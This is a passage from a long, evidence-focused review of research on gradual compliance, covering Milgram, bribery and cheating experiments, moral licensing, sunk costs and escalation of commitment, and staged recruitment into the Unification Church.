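These rates mean less if participants thought the shocks were fake. Milgram reported that, with few exceptions, they believed the shocks were real. They rated how painful the last few shocks had been for the learner at an average of 13.42 on a scale that ended at 14, "extremely painful". Their distress also suggests that many took the situation seriously, although arguing with a stern experimenter might be stressful even for someone who doubted the shocks.

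Martin Orne and Charles Holland objected in 1968 that cues in the laboratory would have made participants suspicious. Later research in Milgram's archive has added to these doubts. Haslam and colleagues, one of whom worked in the archive, write that many participants seem to have been sceptical and that Milgram described some conditions in his notes as hard to take seriously. They add that the experimenter often went beyond his four phrases, so some people Milgram counted as obedient had faced more pressure than the published procedure allowed.

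Scepticism would probably inflate the obedience rates, since someone who thinks the learner is acting has little reason to stop. It could also distort comparisons between conditions if some were more convincing than others. For instance, a man who holds the learner's hand on a shock plate may find the pain more believable than one who hears him through a wall.

In both Polish experiments, the researchers asked participants afterwards whether they had believed the shocks were real. Nobody expressed any doubt in the 2025 experiment, and only one man did in the experiment on revenge. He had seen a film about such studies, and the researchers had already replaced him. These answers are reassuring, because someone who has just given a stranger 150 volts might be expected to claim that he saw through it. They are not conclusive, because participants may have told the professor what they thought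 he wanted to hear.

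## Bribery and cheating: gradual against sudden temptation

In a game where nobody gets hurt, researchers can let some players offer a serious bribe at once and others only after a smaller one, whereas they can't ask people to give a 450-volt shock without working up to it. In the best-known bribery experiments, starting small made the serious bribe less likely. Some experiments on cheating for money have found the opposite.

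### The auction game

Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017), in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, tested the common belief that people become corrupt gradually. Each participant ran an imaginary construction company and competed with one other company for a $120,000 contract in each of five rounds. Both companies could bid up to $50,000 a round, in steps of $10,000. A public official gave the contract to the higher bidder, or split it equally if the bids tied. A player who expects the other to bid the full $50,000 can't do better by bidding less, so ties are the natural outcome.

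The participant could break these ties by bribing the official. The minor bribe was an invitation to a banquet, and the severe one was a private holiday. According to *Leaping into Corruption*, a Scientific American article co-written by two of the researchers, the participant won half of the later ties with the banquet and all of them with the holiday. The table shows what these wins were worth when both companies bid $50,000, before subtracting the cost of the bribe.

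| Bribe | Ties won outright | Average income per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $60,000 |
| Banquet | Half | $90,000 |
| Holiday | All | $120,000 |

The Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* describes a version of the banquet with a weaker effect, giving an advantage in only a quarter of the rounds. That would lower the middle figure to $75,000.

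In the gradual condition, players could offer the banquet first and the holiday later. In the abrupt condition, they could offer only the holiday. The total cost and the final advantage were the same in both conditions.

The first experiment had 86 students, and a computer played both the competitor and the official. In *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, Jacobs reports that the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times as high in the abrupt condition as in the gradual one. For example, if a third of the gradual group had offered the holiday, 71 percent of the abrupt group would have done so at that ratio.

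The other three experiments found the same pattern. The second was larger, ran online and added a condition in which a milder corrupt act followed a more severe one. In the third, players earned real money in proportion to their winning bids. In the fourth, the sums were larger and real people played every role, so a bribe took money from another participant. Players in all four experiments rated the holiday as less moral than the banquet, so they had noticed it was wrong.

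### Stopping at the banquet

*Who Doesn't?* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2015), an earlier study with the same game, shows where players dropped out. In one experiment, students could offer the holiday only if they had already offered the banquet. In the next, a different group could offer the holiday straight away. The second row of the table is an estimate from the published test statistics.

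| How students could offer the holiday | Offered the banquet | Offered the holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Only after the banquet | 42 of 66 (63.6%) | 22 of 66 (33.3%) |
| Straight away | No such option | About 66 of 119 (55%) |

To check something else, the researchers compared the 66 of 119 with 22 of 42, the share among students who had offered the banquet, and found no difference. That comparison leaves out the 24 students who turned down the banquet and so never reached the holiday. With them included, the rate was 22 percentage points lower with the extra step, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

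Refusals at the first step explain only part of this gap. If offering the banquet had not changed anyone's willingness to offer the holiday, and everyone willing to offer the holiday would also have offered the banquet, about 37 of the 66 students would have offered the holiday and only about five would have stopped at the banquet. In fact, 20 stopped there. The two groups came from the same university, but the researchers didn't assign students to them at random, so this is weaker evidence than the 2017 experiments.

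The banquet may simply have given people a convenient place to stop. A player who wanted some advantage without going too far could choose it in the gradual condition, but in the abrupt condition had to choose between the full advantage and none. Offering the banquet secured half the advantage, so the holiday was worth another $30,000 a round to someone who had offered the banquet and $60,000 to someone who had not. The researchers kept the totals equal in 2017, but that doesn't remove this difference.

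Foot-in-the-door usually works differently, because agreeing to the first request doesn't meet the need behind the second. Signing a petition for safe driving doesn't make a lawn sign any less useful. But if a requester offers a recruit a smaller act that earns the same reward, the recruit may settle for it.

The 2015 study also tested whether beliefs about what others do affect bribery. In an online experiment with 259 Americans, some read that almost nobody invites the official on holiday. Their odds of inviting the official were less than half those of people who were told nothing about others. Reading that almost everybody does it made no difference, probably because most participants already thought it was common. A requester may therefore gain little by saying that everyone does this, but a colleague could put a recruit off by saying that hardly anyone does.

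### Cheating that grew in steps

The main experimental evidence for a slippery slope comes from four studies in *The Slippery Slope* (2015), by the management researcher David Welsh and colleagues. Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one study in which 73 students solved maths problems over three rounds, marked their own work and paid themselves in cash from an envelope. The researchers had hidden codes on the papers so they could later check who had taken too much.

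| Group | Pay per correct answer, rounds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|
| Gradual | $0.25, $1.00, $2.50 |
| Abrupt | Nothing, nothing, $2.50 |
| Constant | $2.50, $2.50, $2.50 |

Students in the gradual group cheated at about twice the rate of the others. Students in the constant group had as many chances to cheat, and for more money, so practice at cheating can't explain the difference. Starting with small sums seems to have mattered. But each group had only about 24 students, so the true difference could be much smaller.

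Welsh's group attributes the result to moral disengagement, the ways people talk themselves out of feeling guilty. Taking an extra quarter is easy to excuse, and someone who has excused that may find it easier to excuse a dollar. In another experiment, the researchers prevented cheating by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just before they could cheat. If such a brief prompt is enough, the earlier small acts haven't committed people very firmly.

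In a 2016 experiment, the neuroscientists Neil Garrett, Tali Sharot and colleagues studied how lies grow when people can choose how much to lie. According to Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*, 80 adults saw large pictures of jars holding between £15 and £35 in pennies. They then advised a partner on the amount. The partner, played by an actor, would supposedly see only a smaller picture. Depending on the condition, a false estimate could help or harm the participant, the partner or both. When lying benefited the participant, the lies grew over repeated trials.

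The researchers also scanned the brains of some participants, 25 according to The Scientist's *Lying Repetitively Linked to Decreased Amygdala Activity*. The amygdala, a region involved in processing emotion, responded less as the lies went on. According to the review *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, a drop in this response from one trial to the next predicted how much a person's self-serving dishonesty would grow on the following trial. Sharot explains this as emotional adaptation, in which lying feels bad at first but the feeling fades with repetition.

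This is good evidence that small lies can grow without anyone asking for bigger ones. It doesn't establish that gradual temptation leads people further than sudden temptation, because no group started with a large temptation. The fading response may not have caused the lies to grow. Participants could also have become bolder because nobody had challenged their earlier lies, much as people who help a stranger without trouble may decide that helping is safe.

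### When dishonesty levels off

Later experiments have found that dishonesty doesn't always keep growing. In the first experiment of *Cognitive load promotes honesty* (2022), it declined slightly over time. One possible reason is the payment method. Garrett's group paid participants for one trial picked at random, while the 2022 experiment paid for every correct trial, so people could watch their earnings build up and perhaps felt less need to lie.

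Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, tested this idea directly by asking 76 students to roll a virtual die 20 times and write down the first result of each round, with higher numbers earning more. The students thought nobody could check, but the computer kept a record. Among the half who would be paid for one random round, lying rose over the rounds. Among the other half, who would be paid for all 20 rounds, it rose and then fell.

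The researchers forced the fitted curves to start from zero lies at a "round 0" that never took place, so the curves have to climb at first and make the rise look more certain than it is. A separate analysis without the curves still found that lying changed differently over time in the two groups.

In two further experiments, everyone received the total for all rounds, but some students also got a larger basic fee. The larger fee made these students more satisfied with their pay, and they lied much less.

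| Experiment | Lies in 20 rounds, less satisfied | Lies in 20 rounds, more satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Second (130 students) | 3.43 | 1.51 |
| Third (128 students) | 3.86 | 1.06 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that lying keeps growing only among people who are dissatisfied with their pay. The evidence for this is mixed, because the same analysis found a significant difference between the groups' trends in the first and third experiments but not in the second. The groups differed more clearly in their total number of lies, though even the less satisfied students told the truth in about four rounds out of five. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, people who feel underpaid would be the easiest to lead into repeated dishonesty.

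Many people also stay at one level of dishonesty. *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior* describes a two-round game in which players chose how deceptive a message to send an opponent. In the first round, 85 percent deceived the opponent, and 68 percent of these sent the same message in the second. The researchers count a repeated lie as escalation, but most players didn't escalate in the ordinary sense. Everyone who was honest in the first round was honest again in the second, as one would expect from selection.

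### Why the results may differ

Köbis's and Welsh's groups both assume that people want to profit from wrongdoing and still think well of themselves. Köbis's group thinks this makes a single severe act easier than a series of smaller ones, because each further act threatens the person's self-image again, while someone who bribes once can call it an exception. Welsh's group thinks it makes wrongdoing more likely when it starts small, because a minor act is easier to excuse than a major one. Both could be right if what matters is whether the person recognises each step as a new decision to do wrong.

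The escalation was easy to notice in the auction game, because each bribe required a separate invitation and a private holiday is plainly different from a business dinner. The second decision also came soon after the first. Köbis told the Association for Psychological Science that people may be especially reluctant to repeat corrupt acts when the decisions follow each other quickly. Reactance is an unlikely cause, since nobody was pressing the players to bribe.

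Students in Welsh's experiment cheated the same way in every round, by paying themselves for problems they hadn't solved, and only the reward changed. In the penny-jar task, a lie could grow a little each time without crossing an obvious line. Milgram's switches are more like the penny jars than the two bribes, yet when researchers asked for a single strong shock, they found no sign that the small steps mattered.

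Small increments may also make wrongdoing harder for other people to notice. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked participants in four laboratory studies to watch for cheating. Participants were less likely to criticise someone whose behaviour got worse slowly than someone whose behaviour changed abruptly. Because the studies tested tolerance of other people's misconduct, they can't show that gradual steps make the wrongdoer go further. Gradual steps would still help anyone leading a recruit towards a crime, because the recruit's colleagues might stop a sudden change.

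The 2009 paper is listed on Many Co-Authors, a site that some of Francesca Gino's co-authors set up to record who had collected the data for their joint work. They did so after allegations, which Gino denies, that she had fabricated data in other papers. The listing isn't evidence of a problem, but the result needs an independent replication before it can carry much weight.

To settle the disagreement, an experiment would need to lead people to the same final act while varying the number of steps and whether they took minutes or weeks. The existing studies differ in the final act, the number of steps, the duration and how they paid people, all at the same time. They also measured different outcomes: Köbis's group counted how many people offered the severe bribe, while Garrett's group tracked the size of a lie.

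The temptations were also small. Bribing an official can lead to prison, which would put it in tier 5, but the players risked no punishment. In the 2015 study they had no money at stake either, and the researchers presented the bribes as invitations so that players wouldn't refuse just because bribery looks bad. Welsh's students could gain $2.50 an answer, and most of Wu's could hope for enough to buy a cheap meal. People who take a few dollars when they feel safe may behave differently when they could lose a job.

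Participants in these experiments chose whether to gain something by acting dishonestly, and nobody asked them to do it as a favour. A recruit acting for someone else may gain little, but would disappoint the requester by refusing and can tell themselves that the requester is responsible. At work, people often have both something to gain and a requester to disappoint. *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* (2020) found executives willing to misreport earnings even under a chief financial officer who set a positive tone and was kind to staff.

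### Good deeds that make the next request harder

The first step in the cheating experiments was a small wrong, but in foot-in-the-door it is usually a good deed. A good deed can reduce later compliance, because someone who has just behaved well feels freer to behave badly or to refuse to help. Psychologists call this moral licensing. Self-perception predicts the opposite effect, even when the first step is the same. People can also change direction after misconduct. Association for Psychological Science's *Crimes and misdemeanors* describes the evidence for a slippery slope as mixed, because some people follow one lapse with a worse one while others try to make up for it.

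*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 licensing experiments with a total of 21,770 participants. The average difference between groups was 0.21 standard deviations (Hedges' g). That corresponds to a correlation r of about 0.10, near the bottom of the range that the meta-analyses found for foot-in-the-door, but in the opposite direction.

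Much of this small effect may come from journals' preference for positive results. The average effect was 0.26 in published comparisons and 0.02 in unpublished ones. When Rotella and colleagues adjusted for publication bias, the overall effect fell to about zero or slightly below.

Earlier work had the same problem. The first meta-analysis of moral licensing found an effect of 0.31. *Licensing via Credentials*, which reports a replication of a well-known 2001 licensing experiment, notes that one correction for publication bias reduced that estimate to 0.18 and another reduced it to −0.05, with a margin of error from −0.26 to 0.16. Several recent replications have failed, including some with samples large enough to detect a modest effect.

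The exception is experiments in which participants knew that others would see their choices. There the effect was 0.65, or 0.51 after correction. Where nobody was watching, the corrected effect was −0.01. Rotella and colleagues infer that licensing depends on reputation. A person who has shown others that they are good can then behave slightly worse in front of them without losing that reputation. This would also explain why many of the replications failed, because researchers had moved the experiments online, where participants are usually alone.

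But the evidence for the exception is thin. It comes from 11 comparisons with 546 participants, and plausible values after correction range from 0 to 0.79. Experiments with an observer may also have differed from the others in ways that the analysis couldn't separate.

If the effect is real, it would help explain why an immediate second request from the same person backfired in the experiment by Chartrand and colleagues. People had already shown that requester they were helpful by doing the first favour. But people also tend to take turns doing favours, which would explain the result equally well.

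Licensing could help or hinder someone planning a series of requests. It would make people less willing to grant another charitable request, but it might make them more willing to do something wrong, in which case a requester could begin with good causes and move on to a dishonest act. Some of the original studies did find more lying and cheating after a good deed. But Rotella and colleagues don't expect the effect to extend to serious wrongdoing, such as stealing a car after giving to charity.

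## Escalation of commitment: putting more into a failing choice

People can also run up heavy losses without being asked for anything. In 1976 the organisational psychologist Barry Staw published "Knee-deep in the big muddy", an experiment in which students put more money into a business decision that had gone badly than into one that had gone well. The experiment remains the standard demonstration of escalation of commitment.

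### Staw's experiment

Staw had 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois play a finance executive at a declining company. The executive first chose one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, to receive $10 million for research and development. After reading how both had done over the next five years, the students split another $20 million between the two divisions.

Some students made the first choice themselves, while others read that another executive had made it. In each case, the chosen division had either returned to profit while the other declined, or kept losing money while the other recovered. Staw compared how much of the $20 million each of the four groups gave to the division that had received the first $10 million.

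Students who had made the first choice gave that division more money than students who had inherited the choice. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) gives effect sizes that convert to correlations of about 0.24 for responsibility and 0.27 for bad results. The two also reinforced each other, and students who were responsible for a failed choice were the most committed to it. Chance alone would produce a pattern that strong only about one time in 50.

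Staw attributed this to self-justification. People who move the money elsewhere have to admit that their first decision was wrong, but if they invest more, it may still prove right. Someone who inherited the decision has no need to justify it.

A struggling division's greater need for money would not explain why the students who had chosen it gave it more, since students who inherited the choice could see the same need. It is harder to rule out that those who chose the division still believed it was the better prospect, and funded it again for that reason rather than to protect their self-image.

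### Attempts to repeat it

Dhanda and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 400 adults. The table shows the average amount, out of $20 million, that each group gave to the division chosen first.

| Results of the first choice | Made the first choice | Inherited it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |
| Bad | $8.41 million | $6.99 million |

Responsibility had nearly the same effect as in 1976 (r = 0.20), but people now gave less after bad results rather than more. Those responsible for a failure moved most of the money to the other division, though they still gave the failing division $1.42 million more than people who had inherited it did. After good results the gap was $2.47 million, so responsibility made people favour their own choice whether or not it had failed. This fits a lasting preference for the chosen division better than a need to justify a mistake.

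Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers, writing in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), found no effect of responsibility among 365 Polish speakers. Their sample was one and a half times the size of Staw's and had a good chance of detecting an effect about half as large as the original. Participants invested more in whichever division was doing well. The researchers describe this as consistent with Staw's results, but Staw had found the opposite.

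In Staw's 1976 study, students who made the first choice also had to justify it briefly in writing. Białek and colleagues left this out because Staw's hypothesis did not mention it and because writing reasons down could affect what people remember. If Cialdini is right that active commitments bind people most strongly, the written justification may have produced some of the original effect.

Doubts about Staw's result date back to at least 1986. In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, published that year, Singer and Singer tested only the condition in which people were responsible for a bad result, and saw no escalation. In *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 students, responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but neither was necessary for it. Białek and colleagues also list an experiment in which German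 participants escalated but Chinese participants did not.

These results support a modest tendency for people to stand by their own choices, though some samples don't show it. They give much less support to Staw's more striking claim that failure itself makes people invest more.

### Why people might keep going

People may continue a project because they have already spent money on it, even when they feel no need to defend themselves. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running a company that had spent most of a $10 million budget on a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90 percent complete, a rival began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 (85 percent) said they would spend the last tenth of the budget to finish. When the company had not started and an employee proposed spending its last $1 million on such a plane,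 10 of 60 (17 percent) agreed.

Responsibility explains only part of this. When Arkes and Blumer described the company in the third person, 37 of 58 students (64 percent) still favored finishing the plane, while in a separate group only 2 of 37 favored starting one.

Nearness to completion could explain much of the rest. A company that has almost finished gets a $10 million plane for another $1 million, while one that has not started might get only a cheap plane for that sum. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and tried a version in which the new plane would cost $10 million. Again, only 10 of 60 students would build it. But they never offered anyone a $10 million plane for $1 million without any past spending. Researchers who later varied money spent and nearness to completion separately found reason to doubt that sunk costs are as powerful as the early studies suggested.

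Arkes and Blumer considered another of their scenarios a purer test. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. Of 61 students, 33 (54 percent) chose the $100 trip. In a later version, students imagined that they had won a choice between the two trips on the radio, and so had paid for neither. Of 86 students, 44 (51 percent) still chose the trip worth $100.

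Arkes and Blumer ran this version to see whether the effect weakens when people have none of their own money at stake, and drew no firm conclusion. The result raises a more basic problem, because the prizewinners had no sunk cost. They may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip, despite what the scenario said about enjoyment. The students who had paid could have done the same.

#### Losses that hurt less when added together

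The economist Richard Thaler explained sunk cost effects with prospect theory, an account of how people value gains and losses. According to the theory, each extra dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Someone who has already lost money therefore feels a further loss less than someone starting from zero, and is more willing to risk it for a chance to recover the money.

Thaler's example is a football game in a snowstorm. Let *g* be the pleasure of the game, *c* the unpleasantness of the snow expressed as a sum of money, *p* the ticket price, and *L(x)* the pain of losing *x*. Suppose the game is exactly worth the snow to someone with a free ticket, so that *g = L(c)*. Someone who paid for the ticket will go if

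g − L(c + p) > −L(p)

The left side is the pleasure of going minus the combined pain of the snow and the lost money, and the right side is the pain of wasting the ticket by staying home. For example, if *L(x) = √x*, *c = 16* and *p = 9*, then *g* is √16 = 4, going is worth 4 − √25 = −1, and staying is worth −√9 = −3. The person who paid therefore goes out into the snow, even though the person with the free ticket is indifferent between going and staying.

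The calculation works only if the person hasn't yet written off the $9 spent on the ticket. Someone who wrote it off last week weighs only the pleasure of the game against the trouble of going out in the snow, like the person who got in free.

Prospect theory also holds that people find certain losses especially painful. Stopping a project makes its loss certain, while continuing leaves some chance of avoiding that loss, even when the chance is small and continuing makes the likely loss bigger.

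#### Waste, regret and reputation

Arkes and Blumer thought the motive was a wish not to seem wasteful. They asked students to choose between two identical cooked dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, when they could eat only one. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and 2 chose the $3 dinner. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a registered replication of Arkes's later work on the subject, reproduced two of three results.

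The wish to avoid waste can also stop people from spending. In another scenario, the owner of a printing company could buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for $10,000. When the owner had just spent $200,000 on trucks, 77 percent of participants would buy it, compared with 53 percent when the owner had just spent the money on a press. Past spending therefore tends to keep people on their chosen course, but does not always make them spend more.

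Fear of regret has less support as an explanation. Dhanda and colleagues had 568 Americans imagine a $10 bet on whether a bus would arrive soon. People were no more willing to continue if they had already started the bet, or if they knew they would learn how it turned out. An earlier study in Hong Kong had found both effects.

Other proposed causes involve other people. A manager may continue a project to save face with colleagues, or because jobs and budgets depend on it. These pressures can make continuing sensible for the manager even when it is bad for the company.

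A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found support for several causes of escalation, including personal responsibility. The newer replications are a reason to treat that support with some caution, since weaknesses in the original studies carry over into a meta-analysis.

### Theatre tickets and the passing of time

Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment with real money at the Ohio University theatre. They randomly charged the first 60 people to buy a season ticket either the full price of $15 or a reduced price of $13 or $8. They left out six people who had bought as couples, then collected ticket stubs for the whole season of ten plays.

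| Price paid | People | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used about 0.8 more tickets each than people in either discount group. In the second half, six to nine months after the purchase, the gaps shrank to 0.4 and 0.1, and neither was statistically significant. Arkes and Blumer took this to mean that the money influenced people for about six months and then stopped.

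The evidence is weak even for the first six months. Arkes and Blumer tested only for a difference in the direction they expected. If price had no effect, gaps this large in either direction would occur by chance about 7 or 8 percent of the time. In their overall analysis, they found no significant effect of price and no significant change in it between the two halves, so the experiment does not firmly establish that the effect existed or that it faded.

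The size of the discount also made no difference to attendance. If spending more on tickets makes people go more often, those who paid $13 should have gone more than those who paid $8. Perhaps any discount made the plays seem less worth seeing.

Later research supports the idea that the sunk cost effect fades. A meta-analysis of 98 effect sizes found clear evidence of the effect overall, but it weakened with time when people were deciding whether to use something they had already paid for. Older adults were also less prone to it than younger ones. Anyone who relies on past payments to keep people committed may therefore need to get new payments from them.

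### When the stakes are real

Most of these studies asked people to imagine spending money. Białek and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same participants showed a sunk cost effect in hypothetical scenarios and the reverse effect when they made actual choices. People's answers to scenarios are therefore a poor guide to how much of their own money they would risk.

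Some real choices do show the effect. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021) had people work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. Most people took the free swap, but 23 percent kept the worse ticket. About a third of this was due to the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more because they own it, so the earlier work seems to have influenced roughly 15 percent of participants.

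People can also lose their own money this way outside the laboratory. In penny auctions, every bidder pays their last bid, but only the highest bidder gets the product. Researchers have observed people continuing to bid because of what they have already put in.

People seem to stick with a failing choice less reliably after investing time or effort than after investing money. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated experiments from 2001 and found that the results for money largely held up, while those for time were less consistent. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) report that a series of direct replications failed to reproduce an earlier finding that mental effort produces a sunk cost effect, and that researchers now disagree about whether it does. This matters for a series of small favours because people mostly give time and effort in the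 early steps.

### How this differs from foot-in-the-door, and where the two join

Unlike foot-in-the-door, escalation needs no requester, because the person is continuing a course they have chosen. Arkes and Blumer distinguished the two, doubting that self-perception could explain sunk cost effects. They thought it unlikely that people keep funding a bad investment because they have come to see themselves as the kind of person who does. Escalation also differs from low-ball, in which the person has promised something but not yet invested anything in it.

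Foot-in-the-door and escalation also occur under different conditions. A first favour probably helps the requester most when it goes smoothly, while escalation starts when people learn that their choice is going badly. Paying people for the first favour tends to weaken foot-in-the-door. In escalation, people are the ones paying, and the more they have paid, the more they would have to write off if they stopped.

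Foot-in-the-door and escalation of commitment can combine when an early favour leaves the person with something to lose. Suppose an employee lets a stranger's colleague into the office without a badge, a tier 3 act, and the stranger then asks for a login. The few minutes spent on the first favour are a trivial sunk cost. The employee also risks a reprimand if anyone finds out, which is not a sunk cost because it has not happened yet and may depend on what the employee does next.

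If the stranger hints at reporting the first breach, an employee who refuses will probably be reprimanded. Handing over the login might have no consequences, or the employee might lose their job. People who find sure losses especially painful will be tempted to gamble, even if the gamble is worse on average. Giving in also adds a more serious breach to the first, so the stranger has a stronger threat when they come back.

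This works differently from a change in self-image. It can trap people who dislike what they are doing and have not come to see themselves as helpful to the stranger. It should also reach higher tiers than foot-in-the-door alone, because the pressure grows with the seriousness of what the person has already done. But the first step must itself be compromising, so answering questions or posting a parcel would not be enough unless the requester had hidden the errand's purpose. Fraud victims who pay again to recover their losses are in a related position, though they fear losing money they have already handed over.

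Sunk costs may also change how people judge the act. In *Wronging past rights* (2019), Meyers, Białek and colleagues found that people were more willing to continue a harmful plan they had learned was futile if they had already invested in it. Moral disgust did not cancel the sunk cost effect, as the researchers had thought it might. The participants were judging imagined cases, and a person who might go to prison has a much stronger reason to stop.

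Someone else's investment can also keep a person committed to a choice. Białek and colleagues mention a finding that people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake if someone else had put time, effort and money into it. A recruit may similarly feel some pressure to continue when a requester has visibly gone to trouble for them.

### Leaders who discount warnings

The largest losses attributed to escalation come from organisations. *Vicarious entrapment* describes how the Long Island Lighting Company planned in 1965 to build a nuclear power plant for $70 million and have it running by 1973. The company continued despite overruns, regulatory setbacks and evidence that the plant would be unprofitable. It spent over $6 billion, and the plant never operated commercially.

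Few boards would have agreed to a $6 billion plant in 1965, so the case shows that spending can grow far beyond what would have been approved at the outset. But we can't tell from it how much of the spending was due to sunk costs. At each stage, the remaining cost may have looked small next to the value of a finished plant, and the record would look the same whether managers made honest forecasts that turned out wrong or refused to admit failure.

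In two experiments that bear on how leaders treat warnings, Schultze and colleagues (2012) found that people who had been responsible for starting a project judged information about it in a way that favoured reinvesting. This bias partly explained why responsibility affected how much they invested. Similarly, in Arkes and Blumer's earlier study, students whose company had nearly finished the radar-proof plane gave it a 41 percent chance of financial success, compared with 34 percent among those whose company had not begun.

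A leader can therefore read every warning and still continue in good faith. This is harder to fix than leaders hiding bad news, because sending them more reports won't help much if they discount each one.

Others can exploit this tendency deliberately. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building new plants before opponents noticed. By the time they challenged the licence, the industry would have "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". The executive planned to make stopping look expensive, and expected this to deter the people who could stop the plants without any step-by-step persuasion.

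### What reduces escalation

If responsibility is part of the cause, the most obvious remedy is to hand the decision to someone else. In the replication by Dhanda and colleagues, people who had inherited a failing choice gave it 17 percent less than those who had made it. Real handovers may be less effective. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to replicate Staw, lists a 2022 study on changing who is responsible as having mixed results. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions*, tested having different people make the first and later decisions in a working organisation and found only conditional support for it. A successor may also feel bound by a predecessor's spending, particularly if the predecessor is a friend or still works there.

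Setting limits in advance has better support. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several methods directly and found that people escalated less when they had set a minimum target below which they would change policy. People also escalated less when failure was made less threatening, or when they were judged on how they made the decision rather than on how it turned out. Both of these make it easier to admit a mistake.

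The same reasoning applies to the employee who let in the visitor. An employer who treats every small breach as grounds for dismissal makes the visitor's threats stronger. An employee who can report the first breach and expect only a mild reprimand has much less reason to hand over the login.

A plan to stop and think can reduce escalation even without a fixed limit. In *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, Doerflinger and colleagues (2017) had people form if-then plans to deliberate at a critical moment. This reduced the tendency to stick with a failing course in three experiments, two of them based on poker. Wording may matter too, since Meyers and colleagues cite an experiment in which more people ended the radar-proof plane project when the researchers presented stopping as taking action.

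Publishing a project's costs could improve or worsen decisions about whether to continue it, depending on which costs are published. In 1981, two US senators defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway by pointing to what the government had already spent on it. One of them, Senator Denton, put this at $1.1 billion and called stopping an "unconscionable mishandling" of public money. They may have had other reasons to want the waterway, but they evidently expected the argument to persuade people. Figures for what remains to be spent, and what else that money could buy, would be more useful. A 1986 experiment by Northcraft and Neale found that drawing attention to other uses for the money reduced the sunk cost effect.

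Simply teaching people about sunk costs seems to do little. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to economics students who had covered sunk costs in class that semester. A third of them (20 of 61) chose the more expensive trip, about the same share as psychology students who had never studied economics (22 of 61). But the question may not measure the effect of sunk costs well, so the result is weaker evidence against teaching than it looks.

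Any remedy that makes people quit sooner will also end some projects that would have recovered. In two 2026 experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having persisted with a failing project affected later escalation differently from having abandoned a promising one. A rule for stopping should therefore be tested for both mistakes, but most escalation research has measured only persistence with failing projects.

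## Recruitment and fraud in stages: religious workshops and investment scams

People have given up careers and life savings for religious movements and investment schemes, often after starting with something as small as a weekend away or a reply to a text message. Nobody in the experiments described so far gave up either. Researchers could not randomly assign recruits or scam victims to groups, so it is harder to tell what the early steps contributed. But they have counted how many people dropped out during religious recruitment, and the FBI has recorded how victims of investment scams respond when an agent tells them about the fraud.

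### From a weekend workshop to full-time membership

Sun Myung Moon founded the Unification Church in South Korea in 1954. By the 1970s its members, often called Moonies, were recruiting young people in Britain and the United States through residential workshops. A guest would come for two days, and might then stay for a week and later for three weeks. Those who joined full time usually gave up a job or a degree and moved into one of the movement's centres. This puts joining in tier 4 on the scale set out earlier, although many members later left.

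In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker traced about 1,000 people who went to a two-day workshop in the London area in 1979. According to a review in The Spectator (1984), 10 percent joined for more than a week, and 4 percent were full-time members two years later. Wikipedia's article on the book quotes a looser but compatible summary by the economist Laurence Iannaccone, in which fewer than 25 percent joined for more than a week and 5 percent remained after a year.

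The psychiatrist Marc Galanter published a study of similar American workshops in 1980. Of 104 guests, 74 left after the first two days, 21 dropped out later and nine joined. Six of the nine were still active a few months afterwards.

| Study | Stage | Still involved | Lost since the stage before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barker | Went to a two-day workshop | 100% | |
| Barker | Joined for more than a week | 10% | 90% |
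| Barker | Full-time member two years later | 4% | 60% |
| Galanter | Went to a workshop | 104 people | |
| Galanter | Stayed beyond the first two days | 30 people | 71% |
| Galanter | Joined | 9 people | 70% |
| Galanter | Still active a few months later | 6 people | 33% |

Both studies found that about one guest in ten joined. Galanter's figure is based on only nine joiners, so the true rate at such workshops could be anywhere from about 5 to 16 percent. Most of the people members approached never went to a workshop. If one in 50 had accepted the invitation, Barker's 4 percent would amount to eight lasting members per 10,000 people approached.

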